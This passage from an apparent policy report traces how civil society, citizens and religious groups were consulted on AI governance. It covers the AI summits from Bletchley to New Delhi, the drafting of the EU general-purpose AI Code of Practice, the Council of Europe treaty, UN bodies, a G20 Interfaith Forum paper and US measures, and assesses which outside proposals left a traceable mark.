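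The transfer would be incomplete. An inspector who can find racial bias in a diagnostic tool may not know how to tell whether a model is hiding its knowledge of pathogens, and a government with a limited budget has to decide which kind of inspector to hire first. The argument works better for legal powers, such as access and penalties, than for technical skill. It is a good reply to people who see regulating present harms as a distraction from catastrophic risk, but it doesn't settle how to divide a budget between the two.

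The signatories also wanted researchers to study AI where people use it, and to consider whether AI is the right tool for a task at all. They insisted that any research meant to inform policy should be independent of industry, because companies could not be allowed to "assign and mark their own homework". OpenAI did something close to this in 2026, when it declared vulnerabilities patched before its outside evaluators had verified the fixes. The signatories thought there was already enough evidence for rules on transparency and testing, so gaps in the research were no reason to delay them.

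They acknowledged that only a small subset of the groups working on AI had been invited, so theirs were "the perspectives of a limited few". Groups outside the summit asked for similar things. Computer Weekly reported that more than 100 trade unions and civil society organisations had called the summit a "missed opportunity" in an open letter, saying it concentrated on speculative risks, left out workers and gave large technology companies too much prominence.

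None of these demands became a binding rule at Bletchley. The companies' agreement to tests before release, which the prime minister announced on the second day, was voluntary, and Kak said it would remain "fragile" until lawmakers wrote it into national law. The clearest claim of influence concerns the chair's summary of the discussions. Jeni Tennison, who runs the campaign group Connected by Data, argues in Deccan Herald's *Empty rhetoric of AI summits is failing the public* (2026) that the civil society participants were few but visibly influenced the summary. In it, the UK government credits the earlier events at the learned societies and techUK with helping to make the talks substantive. This influence was modest, since a chair's summary commits nobody to anything. Tennison has no obvious reason to exaggerate it, though, because her organisation was among those meeting outside.

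### The AI Fringe

Groups that were not invited to the summit could take part in other events. Partnership on AI says a community of 25 organisations was behind the AI Fringe, a programme of events held around the summit. A People's Panel on AI, 11 members of the public chosen to be representative, followed the main Fringe events and produced a verdict and recommendations.

*What would an alternative AI Summit look like?* (2023) describes a forum that Connected by Data also held, on the day before the summit. Participants designed five alternative summits, on people power, equity, democracy, economic growth and regulatory capture (when an industry comes to control its regulator). Each group wrote the headline it wanted, then worked out what would have to happen before and after its summit to make that headline true. The people power group thought that scientists and engineers were being heard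 but activists and people from the humanities were not. Its ideas included citizens' juries and access to leaders.

These events let more people speak, and the exercise in working backwards from a headline was probably better planning than most official consultations. But ministers had no duty to respond to the results. Partnership on AI hoped that the Fringe would become a summit tradition. Side events did become a tradition, which helped excluded groups to organise but may also have made it easier for later hosts to keep them out of the official summits.

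### Seoul, May 2024

South Korea and Britain organised the second summit together. At Bletchley, Kak had hoped for "a very different room" in Korea, but according to Velasco and colleagues, the organisers invited the same 28 participants at government level and kept the same format, except that the leaders met by video.

There are few public records of consultation. Britain's technology secretary discussed her aims at an industry event hosted by techUK. The panel included speakers from the British Academy, the Ada Lovelace Institute and the Alan Turing Institute, all of which had attended the Bletchley summit. No public consultation like the one before the Paris summit is known, and no religious body is known to have had a role.

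The summit's main result was the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, in which companies from North America, Europe, the Middle East and Asia, including China, made promises about managing severe risks. Governments got the companies to agree to present their risk frameworks at the Paris summit. Velasco and colleagues consider the commitments the first truly global agreement among so wide a range of advanced AI companies. For the Bletchley signatories this was limited progress, because outsiders could compare a company's conduct only with a framework the company had written itself.

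Civil society groups and technical experts welcomed the Seoul summit's emphasis on safety research and scientific cooperation but were uneasy about who dominated the field of AI safety, according to Computer Weekly's *AI Action Summit review*. No clause in the Seoul texts is known to have come from their requests.

### Paris, February 2025

France invited many more people to its summit and broadened the agenda. Almost 1,000 guests from business, government and civil society attended the first day at the Grand Palais, and world leaders came on the second, according to AI for Good's *AI Action Summit report*. Computer Weekly lists the summit's five work streams as AI in public services, jobs, culture and innovation, trust, and international governance. Organisations with no particular expertise in frontier risk could therefore take part. Creative Commons, the non-profit known for its copyright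 licences, attended as an official participant, as it explains in *The AI Action Summit & Civil Society’s (Possible) Impact* (2025).

Five organisations ran a two-part consultation before the AI Summit: a technology policy hub at the university Sciences Po, the AI & Society Institute, the French Digital Council (a government advisory body), the non-profit The Future Society, and the online consultation platform Make.org. The insurer AXA, the consultancy Capgemini Invent and the organisation Fathom supported the part for citizens, according to *Consultations ahead of the AI Summit*.

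From 18 September to 4 November 2024, citizens could submit proposals online and vote on other people's. They could also mark a proposal as a favourite, as realistic or as nonsense, and an algorithm used all these responses to identify popular ideas. Make.org's *What are your ideas for shaping AI to serve the public good?* (2024) reports 11,661 participants, 649 proposals and 121,325 votes, or about ten votes per participant and 187 per proposal.

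The most popular groups of ideas were to monitor the spread of AI and define its role in society (86% agreement), to harmonise ethics and global governance (85%), to use AI to protect democracy (84%) and to strengthen the law (81%). Few people would vote against most of these, so the contested proposals are more informative. Voters split 43% to 43% on using AI to simplify administration, and 55% rejected its use to help judges deal with repeat offenders. More voters supported than opposed a proposal to ban AI outright as a nuisance that destroys jobs (44% to 38%) and another to stop using AI because of its perverse uses (49% to 39%).

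Neither idea appears among the priorities that the organisers took to the summit. It was reasonable to leave them out, since a narrow lead in a self-selected vote is poor evidence that the public wants a ban. But the organisers relied on the same vote when they announced "strong demand for robust governance". People aged 55 or over cast 53% of the votes but make up 42% of the population, while those aged 25 to 44 cast 18% and make up 29%. Unlike the members of a deliberative poll, the voters had no common briefing and no chance to question specialists. The exercise was a good way to collect ideas and find out which ones people disliked, but it could not show what an informed public would want.

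The Future Society's *Citizens and Experts Unite* describes the other half, a consultation of more than 200 experts from universities, non-profits, unions and scientific bodies on five continents. The combined results came down to five priorities:

- global governance with a part for civil society and poorer countries, supported by an international scientific panel on AI risks;
- shared safety standards, with thresholds for oversight and a report card on companies' promises;
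- education about AI, and a task force on disruption to jobs;
- environmental standards, including a public ranking of models by sustainability;
- AI for public purposes such as health care, supported by an "AI Commons Initiative".

The organisers presented these priorities at the Paris headquarters of the OECD on 9 December, two months before the summit. Anne Bouverot, President Macron's envoy for the summit, thanked the participants and was glad that they were "calling us to action". She did not say which proposals France would adopt or why it might reject others. No official point-by-point reply is known, so checking whether the priorities were adopted means comparing them with what the summit produced.

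The nearest match is Current AI, a foundation for public interest AI whose founding members include Kenya, Germany and Chile, according to techUK's *What were the outcomes of the Paris AI Action Summit?*. Its purpose is similar to that of the AI Commons Initiative, but public service AI was already a work stream, and France might well have launched the foundation anyway. Tennison puts its funding at €400 million over five years, or €80 million a year, and compares that with more than $200 billion invested in AI in 2025.

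The scientific panel is weaker evidence that the consultation had influence. The UN has since created one, but governments had agreed to it in September 2024, while citizens were still voting. The summit's final statement included sustainability as a theme, as participants had asked, but the statement was voluntary and could not create the mandatory standards they wanted. techUK's account of the statement's priorities does not mention thresholds for oversight, although the think tank CFG had also called for them in its *Policy Recommendations for the AI Action Summit*, arguing that other dangerous industries rely on them.

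The statement included the aim of preventing market concentration, which had been Kak's main theme at Bletchley fifteen months earlier. Nobody has shown that it came from her, and competition authorities had been making the same point. The best-documented effect at Paris is a narrower one, on a pledge that covers the rights of data enrichment workers, the people who label and check the material used to train models. Partnership on AI's *The AI Action Summit* reports that the organisation's guidelines informed the pledge. This is the organisation's own account, but the guidelines were public, so others can compare them with the pledge.

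France also had aims that did not come from the consultation. CSIS's *France’s AI Action Summit* explains that President Macron wanted to present AI optimistically and encourage its adoption, whereas the earlier summits had emphasised safety. Tennison accepts that there was a genuine attempt to collect views from around the world, but thinks that the wish to promote French companies and attract investment decided the agenda. The United States and Britain did not sign the summit's statement. Its opening paragraph, reproduced by the Prime Minister of Canada, lists civil society among the participants but does not show whether anyone acted on what these groups had asked for.

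### New Delhi, February 2026

The fourth summit was the first that people could attend without an invitation, and the first held in what its supporters call the Global Majority. India organised the preparations through seven working groups, on subjects including jobs, social inclusion, science and trustworthy AI. No known public record shows a proposal from a charity or religious body passing through one of these groups into the final text.

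Alondra Nelson, a former White House science official who had signed the Bletchley communiqué, said that civil society organisations had access to the site but were shut out of the main discussions on the fourth day, when the heads of the large technology companies appeared. Alanoca and Okolo report that she made this complaint on the summit's only all-women panel, which the organisers had scheduled in a distant room for the last session of the last day. The summit also overlapped with Chinese New Year and the start of Ramadan, which kept some people away.

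Tennison is harsher. She describes students brought in to raise attendance, women added to panels at the last minute, and a main day with no time for dialogue or dissent. Roadside banners, she notes, announced that AI stood for "All Inclusive". Her article is polemical, and these critics belong to a fairly small circle; Okolo and Nelson both signed the 2023 communiqué. A student from Delhi attending her first AI conference might describe the week more favourably. Still, the critics agree about the restricted day, which matters more than the number of people who attended.

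However, on 20 February AI Safety Connect, which organises meetings on frontier risk alongside the summits, brought together ministers from Singapore and Malaysia, the secretary-general of the OECD and a vice-president of the World Bank. Its local partner was the Digital Empowerment Foundation, an Indian group that works at the grassroots. Digital Watch's *Policymaker's Guide to International AI Safety Coordination* (2026) records a serious discussion in which the Malaysian minister, Gobind Singh Deo, warned that standards have no effect without an agency to enforce them, much as the Bletchley signatories had. Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of the Future of Life Institute, told the panel that the race inside the leading laboratories was the greatest danger and called for a slowdown.

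An outside group was able to make a case about frontier AI to people in government. To do this, it created its own forum with the Future of Life Institute as one of the sponsors, which few charities or temples could arrange. The hour-long session started at five o'clock on the last afternoon.

The G20 Interfaith Forum's *The Faith Dimension*, a list of religious work on AI up to February 2026, credits the Hindu leader Chinmay Pandya, of the Gayatri Pariwar movement, with a "major session" at the summit. This is more than any faith group is known to have had at Bletchley. The list does not record what speakers asked for or whether officials replied. It includes the Sikh consultation on invented scripture as a separate entry and does not connect it with the summit. Pandya had also held an event with Indian ministers, so the host government already knew him. A prominent session for one tradition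 is welcome, but a host that chooses the religious speakers can favour those it already has good relations with.

The same list describes the British Commission that grew out of the Bletchley summit as "somewhat faded", with efforts continuing through the Good Faith Partnership. The Commission had no known part in the New Delhi summit.

| Summit | Invitation | Consultation beforehand | Traceable effect of outside groups |
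|---|---|---|---|
| Bletchley Park, 2023 | About 100 people; 46 academic and civil society entries on the list, none religious | 24 events, mainly through learned societies and industry bodies | Some influence on the chair's summary, according to a critic |
| Seoul, 2024 | Same 28 government-level participants | Industry event with three research bodies; no known public consultation | None known |
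| Paris, 2025 | Almost 1,000 guests on the first day | 11,661 citizens and more than 200 experts | Pledge on data workers, by Partnership on AI's account; possible influence on public interest AI |
| New Delhi, 2026 | Open to the public, but main discussions restricted; 600,000 recorded | Seven working groups | None known |

### Broad attendance and concrete agreement

The table seems to support a common view among diplomats that small meetings get more done. Velasco and colleagues describe a trade-off in which legitimacy grows as more countries take part, but the ability to reach concrete results tends to shrink. Bletchley and Seoul had 28 participants each. Bletchley produced a declaration that both the United States and China signed, and Seoul produced a set of promises from companies. Paris brought people from more than 100 countries, but two important countries did not sign its declaration.

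Four summits are too few to prove this, and other things changed between them. Donald Trump, who disliked AI regulation, returned to the presidency three weeks before the Paris summit, and his government would probably have refused a similar statement at a meeting of 28 countries. France and India also wanted investment more than safety commitments. A small summit with those aims might have produced no more than a large one did.

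The argument is also about governments. Charities and churches don't sign the text, so they cannot block it. Inviting fifty more of them would take up seats and speaking time, which are limited in a small venue. It would not make agreement between the United States and China any harder, unless the negotiators could no longer speak privately. A host could address that concern by opening the discussions to these groups and keeping the final negotiations private.

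Velasco and colleagues suggest 16 possible members for the core track of their two-track plan, along with membership criteria that include a country's AI capabilities and its jurisdiction over leading developers. They also advise putting most of the political effort into that track. Civil society would thus mainly take part in the wider track, which is less likely to produce a declaration, while AI companies might observe the core one. It is hard to see why companies should be allowed to observe it and consumer groups should not, since neither would vote. Two of the memo's 30 authors worked at Google DeepMind, though not all of the 30 endorse every recommendation.

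The memo warns that a steering committee with outside members can be ineffective if those members are tokens without influence over decisions. Arnstein calls this placation, and the remedy, as in her case, is to settle in advance what the outside members can change.

### The Global Majority

In *The Global Majority in International AI Governance*, Okolo and Raji (2026) use "Global Majority" for countries in Africa, Asia, the Caribbean, Latin America and Oceania that have been economically marginalised and whose communities have been treated as racial minorities. They argue that a few companies and Western governments set the terms of AI governance, so other countries have to adopt rules and systems designed for different conditions. These countries also have less money for education and computing, which leaves them with fewer specialists to send to negotiations, so their exclusion tends to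 continue.

The possible core group in the summit memo includes China, India, Singapore and the United Arab Emirates, but no country in Africa or Latin America. Kenya, Nigeria, Rwanda, Brazil and Chile, which all took part at Bletchley, would move to the outer track. The criteria for the core group are relevant to controlling frontier models, since Rwanda, for example, has no leading developer to regulate, but they are a poor guide to who bears the consequences of those models.

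Governments from outside Europe and North America have had more places than civil society groups from the same regions. Only about six of the 46 academic and civil society entries on the Bletchley list came from these regions, among them the African Commission on Human and People's Rights, the National University of Cordoba in Argentina and the Chinese Academy of Sciences. *AI and Democracy* reports that the Paris citizens' consultation accepted contributions in English or French. This helped people in Senegal more than people in Indonesia or rural India. Organisers can reach more countries by adding languages, which costs much less than flying in delegates.

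Moving the summit to New Delhi had a limited effect. Alanoca and Okolo credit India with a less Western agenda, built around "middle powers" and national control of AI, but they think the summit continued France's move away from safety and governance towards innovation and national champions. A government's participation also does not guarantee that its country's minorities, unions or critics will be heard. This matters especially for faith groups, because a community such as the Sikhs may have a complaint that no government has any interest in raising.

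### Geneva

Switzerland will host the next summit, in Geneva in 2027. No rules are known for who may take part or how the hosts will use the submissions they receive. AI Safety Connect is the only outside group with a firm plan, having told its participants that it will hold an event there.

Alanoca and Okolo want discussions held in the open, a role for civil society in designing the agenda, dates that suit people from different places, and help with visas and costs in one of the world's most expensive cities. Tennison hopes that a country with long experience of direct democracy will take public participation seriously, but fears that late planning will prevent it, as it did at the earlier summits. After a year of seminars, the think tank Renaissance Numérique (2025) published three proposals for including civil society, only four days before leaders arrived in Paris. The Social Science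 Research Council's *A Citizens Track on AI Governance* proposes a more permanent scheme, in which public deliberation in many countries would feed into global meetings.

The hosts could easily adopt parts of this if they decide early. They could publish the draft agenda while outsiders can still change it, give civil society observers the same access as companies, and publish a reply to each main proposal alongside the final statement. A religious or community group that can't easily afford a flight to Geneva would gain more from a written reply than from accreditation to attend.

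## How law-making and international bodies have consulted them

Laws and treaties can bind AI developers, unlike the declarations issued at AI summits. A single clause in a law or treaty may therefore matter more than a place at several summits, and companies have more reason to fight over it. The best public record of such a fight concerns the EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, which a group of experts drafted in 2024 and 2025 with about a thousand participants.

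### The EU Code of Practice

The EU AI Act sets out in general terms what developers of general-purpose models must do, and the Code explains how they can do it. Signing the Code is voluntary, but developers that sign and keep to it have a simpler way to show that they are obeying the Act. Under Article 56 of the Act, the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises these models, may invite developers to help draft the Code, and civil society organisations may support the work (European Parliamentary Research Service [EPRS], 2025). They had no right to be included, so the Commission did more than the law required when it let in hundreds of organisations.

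Nearly 1,000 people attended the online opening session on 30 September 2024, according to the European Commission's *First workshop for general-purpose AI model providers* (2024). Gil Gasiola (2025), in *Delayed, Yet Full of Promise*, later put the number of participants at more than 1,400. Thirteen independent experts selected by the Commission ran four working groups and wrote the text. One group dealt with transparency and copyright. The other three dealt with how to assess systemic risk (the Act's term for large-scale harm from the most capable models), how to reduce it by technical means, and how companies should govern it.

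The European Commission planned four drafting rounds, with three meetings for each working group, and said participants could comment at the meetings or in writing within two weeks. Three drafts preceded the final version, which the Commission published on 10 July 2025. Submissions to the experts fell by about a fifth, from 427 in the opening consultation to 354 on the first draft and 336 on the second, according to the introduction reproduced in Digital Watch's *Third Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*. This may mean that some participants were satisfied, or that small organisations could not keep up.

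In the *Third Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025), the experts thanked participants for feedback that had led to "substantial changes". They published each draft, so anyone could see what had changed, but not whose comments had prompted the changes.

### Separate meetings for developers

Developers could attend the working groups like everyone else, but the Commission also invited them to separate workshops with the chairs in each drafting round, saying the Code was mainly for them. That is a fair reason to ask them whether a rule is workable, since a developer knows better than a charity how long a safety test takes. But developers also had the most to gain from weak rules, and the other participants couldn't hear what they said there. The Commission promised to give everyone minutes of the workshops, without attributing remarks to individuals.

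Participants told two campaign groups, Corporate Europe Observatory and LobbyControl, that the minutes never arrived. The groups' investigation, *Coded for Privileged Access*, draws on interviews, some of them anonymous, and confidential lobbying papers. It reports that 15 American companies made up nearly half of those invited to the developers' workshops. About 350 other organisations had to rely on the working groups and the large general sessions.

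For those meetings, participants submitted questions beforehand through an online tool and voted on each other's. The AI Office normally took the ten most popular. Participants could not unmute themselves or write in a chat, but they could apply in advance for a speaking slot and react to speakers with emojis. At ten questions each, twelve working-group meetings would cover only 120. Voting also favours concerns that many participants share, so a question about how models treat one small religion would have had little chance of reaching the top ten.

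The European Writers' Council asked for a list of participants and did not get one. Its secretary-general, Nicole Pfister Fetz, wrote down the names she saw on the screen and looked them up afterwards to find possible allies. The deadline for requesting a slot to discuss a document sometimes passed before anyone had seen it. Civil society organisations had long wanted their own workshop but got one only after the third draft. Dinah van der Geest of the free speech group Article 19 said the organisers told them at the workshop that only minor changes were still possible.

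In January 2025 Google made the opposite complaint, telling the Commission that other stakeholders "heavily outweighed" developers. Other organisations did outnumber developers by about ten to one, but a developer that can speak directly to the person writing the rules does not need a majority to influence them. Two critics of the process, Nemitz and Oueslati (2025), argued in *How US Firms Are Weakening the EU AI Code of Practice* that a few leading American companies again received privileged access near the end of the drafting.

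The Commission had also hired the consultancies Wavestone and Intellera and the think tank CEPS to support the drafting. All three had commercial or membership ties to large AI companies. Wavestone, for example, won a Microsoft partner award in late 2024 while working on the Code. Insiders said the contractors reviewed or summarised written comments for the drafters. Christoph Demmke, a professor of public management, told the campaign groups that such ties are not automatically a conflict of interest, though they could be a political problem. Euronews (2025) reported that the groups took the matter to the European Ombudsman in June. Publishing every submission beside its summary would have let outsiders check whether the contractors had left anything out.

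### What changed between the drafts

The second draft divided risks into two lists. Developers had to look for the systemic risks on the first list, such as nuclear risks and loss of human oversight, whereas the second list was only for consideration. Large-scale illegal discrimination was on the first list. Google and Microsoft sent EU governments papers asking, in identical words, for it to be moved to the second, and the third draft moved it. Under that draft, developers would have to check for discrimination only if it was reasonably foreseeable and specific to the model's most advanced capabilities.

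In a joint letter, 5Rights Foundation's *Civil society's urgent warning* (2025), sixteen organisations and individuals objected that the third draft made it optional to assess risks to fundamental rights and the risk that models would produce child sexual abuse material or non-consensual intimate images. Their main criticism was that developers would no longer have to investigate which risks a model posed and could instead choose from a list. An outside assessor would then examine only the risks the developer had chosen. For instance, if a developer did not select discrimination, nobody would have to test whether its model wrote worse job references for people with Muslim names.

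In the letter, the signatories also respond to the drafters' reasons. One was that the Code should build on companies' existing safety frameworks so that companies could comply easily. The signatories replied that only one of the frameworks the drafters had mentioned made a serious attempt to address human rights or child abuse material. The drafters also argued that harm to people's rights arises mostly in the products that other companies build on a model, so those companies should deal with it. This argument has some force, since a developer can't foresee every use of its model. But a bias that a model acquires in training can reappear in hundreds of products whose makers can't retrain the model.

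The remaining disagreement was about the law. The drafters held that a systemic risk had to come from a model's high-impact capabilities, and that most harms to rights did not. The signatories thought this misread the Act, and politicians who had negotiated it agreed. In March, eight current and former members of the European Parliament had told the Commission of their "great concern".

The final text was a compromise, as the law firm Gilbert + Tobin's *EU's general purpose AI code* explains. Fundamental rights did not return to the fixed list of systemic risks, but developers must also draw up their own list of risks that could stem from the model and be systemic, taking account of a broad set of factors. This restored part of the duty to investigate that the signatories had asked for, though developers still judge which risks belong on their own list.

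Brando Benifei, one of the Parliament's lead negotiators on the Act, said that provisions on fundamental rights and copyright had been secured in the final draft, according to IAPP's *European Commission receives final version of general-purpose AI code of practice*. The politicians probably made a difference, because the drafters were interpreting a law they had helped to write. The civil society letter, the politicians' letter and the late workshop came so close together that outsiders cannot separate their effects. In *The EU GPAI Code of Practice*, WITNESS, a human rights group that works with video, calls the final Code a significant step but criticises the "closed-doors process" with industry.

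Companies also won changes on copyright. The second draft would have made them check the copyright status of datasets they obtained from others, while the third called only for "reasonable efforts" to obtain adequate information. It is harder to show that lobbying caused these changes than the campaign groups suggest. The drafters may have found the companies' arguments convincing, and they also faced pressure from elsewhere. Euronews (2025) reported in April that the American government's mission to the EU had written to the Commission to object to the Code. Still, the text on both discrimination and copyright moved in the direction companies wanted soon after they asked.

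The companies could refuse to sign the Code, an advantage that better meetings would not have removed. One civil society representative said that without the companies' signatures the Code would be "a joke". Meta eventually refused. Reporters Without Borders, which defends press freedom, left the process in protest, but its departure didn't threaten the Code in the same way. Other groups stayed because they feared the text would get even weaker without them, although they knew their presence helped legitimise it.

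According to the European Commission, signatories have formed a taskforce since the Code's publication to promote its consistent application, with the AI Office as chair. Only developers sign the Code, so civil society organisations cannot join the taskforce as signatories. Many practical questions will come up there, so the groups that commented on the drafts will need another way to learn how companies are interpreting the Code.

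### Article 17 and the churches

None of the letter's sixteen signatories was a church, mosque or humanist association. Since the Commission did not release a full list of participants, it is hard to say whether any such group took part in the drafting. But faith and belief groups have a route to the EU's institutions that other civil society organisations lack. Article 17 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union requires the EU to maintain an "open, transparent and regular dialogue" with churches and religious communities, and with philosophical and non-confessional organisations such as humanist associations.

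The article does not specify when in the making of a law this dialogue should happen, or require the institutions to answer what they hear. The duty still has some effect. The European Humanist Federation complained to the European Ombudsman after the Commission refused to hold a seminar it had proposed. In 2013 the Ombudsman found that the refusal was maladministration, and the Commission then issued guidelines on the dialogue. A group could also complain to the Ombudsman if the Commission refused to discuss AI, but the most it could get is a meeting.

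The European Parliament held a seminar on AI ethics as part of the dialogue in 2019, early enough to influence the AI Act, which the Commission proposed two years later. No clause of the Act or the Code is known to have come from the seminar, and a general discussion of ethics gives lawmakers little to put into a bill. Humanists UK was still recommending a format for regular dialogue to the Parliament in June 2026, which suggests that none had yet been settled for AI.

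Article 17 would be more useful if the Commission sent these groups each draft of a measure that affects them. Under that arrangement, a Sikh organisation could have asked for the Code to cover invented scripture, for example, and the drafters could have replied that this was too narrow for a list of systemic risks. Churches might rightly object that other charities deserve the same treatment, but the Commission could send drafts to those charities too.

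### The Council of Europe's convention

The Council of Europe, a human rights organisation of 46 states that is separate from the EU, spent about two years negotiating a treaty on AI and human rights, which it adopted in May 2024. Civil society organisations, companies and academics could attend the full meetings of the negotiating committee as observers and comment on drafts, but they could not attend the drafting group, where governments negotiated the wording. Euractiv reported in January 2023 that the United States had asked for this arrangement because it did not want to reveal its positions to people who did not represent a country.

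Civil society observers protested that the negotiators were losing observers' expertise and departing from the Council's own standards of openness. Governments may be more willing to compromise in private, but observers who see only the results cannot tell which government raised an objection or answer it while it is being discussed.

The observers campaigned against letting states exempt private companies, and against a broad exemption for national security. The final treaty covers public authorities and companies acting for them, but lets each state choose how to deal with risks from other private companies. It also exempts activities that protect national security. The observers mostly lost both arguments, though they might have lost them in an open meeting too, because several governments held firm views on both.

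The Holy See, the central government of the Catholic Church, took part in the negotiations as one of 11 states that were not members of the Council, because it has a status in international law that no other religion has. It could presumably enter the drafting group even though Amnesty International or a federation of Protestant churches could not.

Article 19 of the treaty commits governments to seek public discussion and consultation on important questions about AI, "as appropriate". Civil society organisations can cite this commitment to a government that has ratified the treaty, but the qualification leaves the government considerable freedom to decide that a question does not call for consultation.

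### The United Nations

In August 2025 the UN General Assembly adopted resolution 79/325, which created the Global Dialogue on AI Governance and the scientific panel that advises it. The Dialogue is open to governments and other stakeholders. Panel members, by contrast, serve as individuals. The General Assembly appoints them after an open call for candidates, and no more than two may share a nationality or an employer. A theologian with suitable expertise could apply, but could not represent a church on the panel.

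This rule makes sense for a body that summarises evidence. Disagreements about values belong in the Dialogue. Non-state participants could submit written views and join discussions there, while governments kept control of the UN's decisions.

Each Dialogue produces a summary written by its two co-chairs rather than an agreement that governments negotiate line by line. No government can veto a sentence in the summary, so awkward opinions are easier to include, but no government has accepted them either. There is no known public reply to the main proposals among the more than 1,500 submissions, and the first meeting, in Geneva in July 2026, is not known to have changed any developer's obligations. The next Dialogue will be in New York in 2027.

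### The G20 Interfaith Forum's paper

Religious groups sometimes write their own policy proposals instead of waiting for a consultation. The G20 Interfaith Forum, an independent association that holds meetings alongside the G20 group of large economies, had discussed AI since 2023. In May 2026 it produced its first formal policy paper on the subject, *AI Innovation and Human Dignity* (Richardson, 2026). Richardson wrote the paper with John Havens, who works on technical standards for ethical AI, and William Jones of the Future of Life Institute. It is a discussion draft, and the Forum planned to revise it for its annual gathering in Salt Lake City that October.

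The paper sets out eleven faith perspectives: Catholic, Muslim, Jewish, Hindu, American ecumenical, Eastern Orthodox, Latter-day Saint, Buddhist, Sikh, Shinto and interfaith. Richardson finds that they share worries about war, the environment, unequal access to AI, young people's relationships and learning, privacy and religious belief. Some also contribute ideas that a secular policy paper might lack. One Muslim scholar defends the right of individuals and whole communities to refuse AI, and Buddhist contributors want policy to protect human attention.

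These perspectives are uneven evidence of what believers think. Richardson acknowledges that some traditions have made no formal statement, so the paper relies on individual members. The Hindu entry mostly describes the declaration of the New Delhi summit, which was an agreement among governments. The Shinto entry names only Audrey Tang, a former Taiwanese minister. No humanist view appears. The interfaith entry includes a long paragraph on the Future of Life Institute, which employs one of the lead writers. The paper could help a government official choose questions for a community, but the official would still need to consult that community.

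The Forum recommends that religious groups develop courses on AI and build benchmarks for how models describe each tradition. It recommends that G20 governments protect freedom of religion or belief in AI policy, refuse AI systems legal personhood so that companies stay responsible for them, set up a global task force on children's well-being, and establish international standards with regulatory oversight. The recommendation on standards includes free or cheaper AI for poorer countries and a ban on autonomous weapons.

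The proposals on children and legal responsibility are specific enough for a government to accept or reject. For example, a company would have to show that a system was safe and beneficial for young people before releasing it widely. The proposal on standards is much harder to act on because it covers energy use, working conditions, weapons and prices without naming a regulator for any of them.

About two weeks after the date on the draft, the Forum discussed it at Georgetown University in Washington. Wadsworth reports in *Artificial Intelligence and Human Dignity* that participants called for enforceable rather than voluntary limits, and for thorough testing before gradual release. A closing session advised faith groups to "lead with an offer rather than an ask", and to put their proposals in terms that policymakers can act on. It also identified government debt, rather than AI, as the most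 promising subject for a concentrated campaign.

No G20 government is known to have replied to the paper. The United States, which held the G20 presidency in 2026, wanted to speed up AI development, and the Forum tried to link its proposals to that aim by stressing "human flourishing", a phrase from one of President Trump's executive orders. In *AI Innovation and Human Dignity*, a summary of the draft, Wadsworth describes the main difference as one of scope, since the Forum wants the whole world to benefit. The disagreement seems wider, because the Forum also asks for regulators, while Trump prefers self-policing.

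In 2025 an alliance of 38 countries that promotes religious freedom issued a statement on AI, urging governments and companies to watch for harmful outputs and protect vulnerable communities. Only 12 members signed it, and the United States was not among them, even though the State Department supports the alliance. This is another discouraging sign for the Forum, whose first request to governments is close to what the statement had already asked for.

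### California's report and the White House accord

After vetoing a strict AI safety bill in 2024, California Governor Gavin Newsom asked a group led by three academics and policy experts to advise on frontier AI. The group published a draft report in March 2025, took more than 100 public comments, and published the final version in June. The report recommended more transparency from developers, protection for whistleblowers, reporting of harmful incidents and third-party assessment.

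California's S.B. 53, which Newsom signed that September, follows much of this advice. It requires developers to publish their safety frameworks and report serious incidents, and it protects their employees who raise concerns about catastrophic risk. It also sets up a channel for the public to report serious safety incidents to a state agency, so early witnesses of harm can go to someone other than the company. However, the agency may have no power to act if the harm is less than catastrophic. The law does not require the third-party assessments that the report had favoured.

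The comments made the experts more likely to notice a mistake or a neglected group. Their effect on the law is harder to establish, because no clause of S.B. 53 is known to come from a particular comment and the report's main recommendations were already in the draft. A faith group could easily read the draft and send its objections, but it would be one of more than a hundred commenters, and the experts did not have to reply.

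The White House accord of 29 September 2026 was an agreement between President Trump and six companies: Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI. AP reported at the time that the companies promised internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee to oversee AI risks. No court can enforce the accord. No charity, religious body, union or independent research institute signed it, and none is known to have helped write it. There was no public draft or call for comments.

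Outsiders may still help carry out the accord, since an outside auditor could consult affected groups and publish its findings. But the government and the companies settled the auditor's role without those groups, so nobody taking part was mainly concerned with making the audits public. Speed is the best defence of this procedure. A president can announce an accord within weeks, whereas California took about a year from the veto to the new law. But companies can break these promises without penalty, so delaying them by a month for public comment would have done very little harm.

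### How the Global Index scores consultation

These cases come from places with active civil society groups and many published documents. The *Global Index on Responsible AI* (Adeleke, Adams and colleagues, 2026) offers a wider comparison, covering 135 countries and jurisdictions with evidence from November 2023 to September 2025. One of its 38 indicators assesses what governments do to include civil society organisations in AI policy.

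Researchers in each country check whether the government consulted civil society organisations when it drafted its national AI policy, whether the policy provides for continuing participation or oversight, and whether any such arrangement is working in practice. They also ask whether the policy's provisions cover diversity and inclusion, accountability, and resources, scoring each 1 for yes, 0.5 for partly and 0 for no. A policy that guarantees a diverse membership, partly addresses accountability and provides no resources would average 0.5 on these questions. If the policy is only a draft, researchers halve the score for its provisions.

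Only 36 of the 135 countries, or 27%, have operational mechanisms for civil society to take part, although 73 have a national AI policy or something equivalent, according to the publisher's press release, Zawya's *Artificial intelligence (AI) is Advancing Faster Than Governments Can Protect People*. The average overall score was about 35 out of 100.

A country's overall score depends almost entirely on things other than consultation. The Index has five equally weighted dimensions, and this indicator makes up 10% of one of them, so it adds at most two points out of 100. A government that never spoke to a charity could still rank highly. For readers interested in participation, the score on this indicator is more useful than the overall score.

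Adeleke and colleagues state that the Index records whether measures exist, not whether they work. A process like the EU's, with muted participants and one late workshop, would probably count as consultation. The Index's researchers rely on public documents. This puts secretive governments at a disadvantage, but it may also mean that the researchers miss informal contact with religious leaders in countries where little is written down. The indicator doesn't separate faith or belief groups from other organisations. To learn whether participation had any effect, researchers would have to compare drafts, submissions and final texts, which is partly possible for the EU Code.

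### Where a change can be traced

The clearest change in favour of outside groups is the duty in the final EU Code to look for risks beyond the fixed list. It followed the publication of a draft, a specific objection to the draft's wording, and support from politicians with authority over the underlying law. The number of participants seems to have mattered much less. A thousand people had joined the EU process by the time the third draft weakened the rules on discrimination, and the UN received more than a thousand submissions without any known effect on developers.

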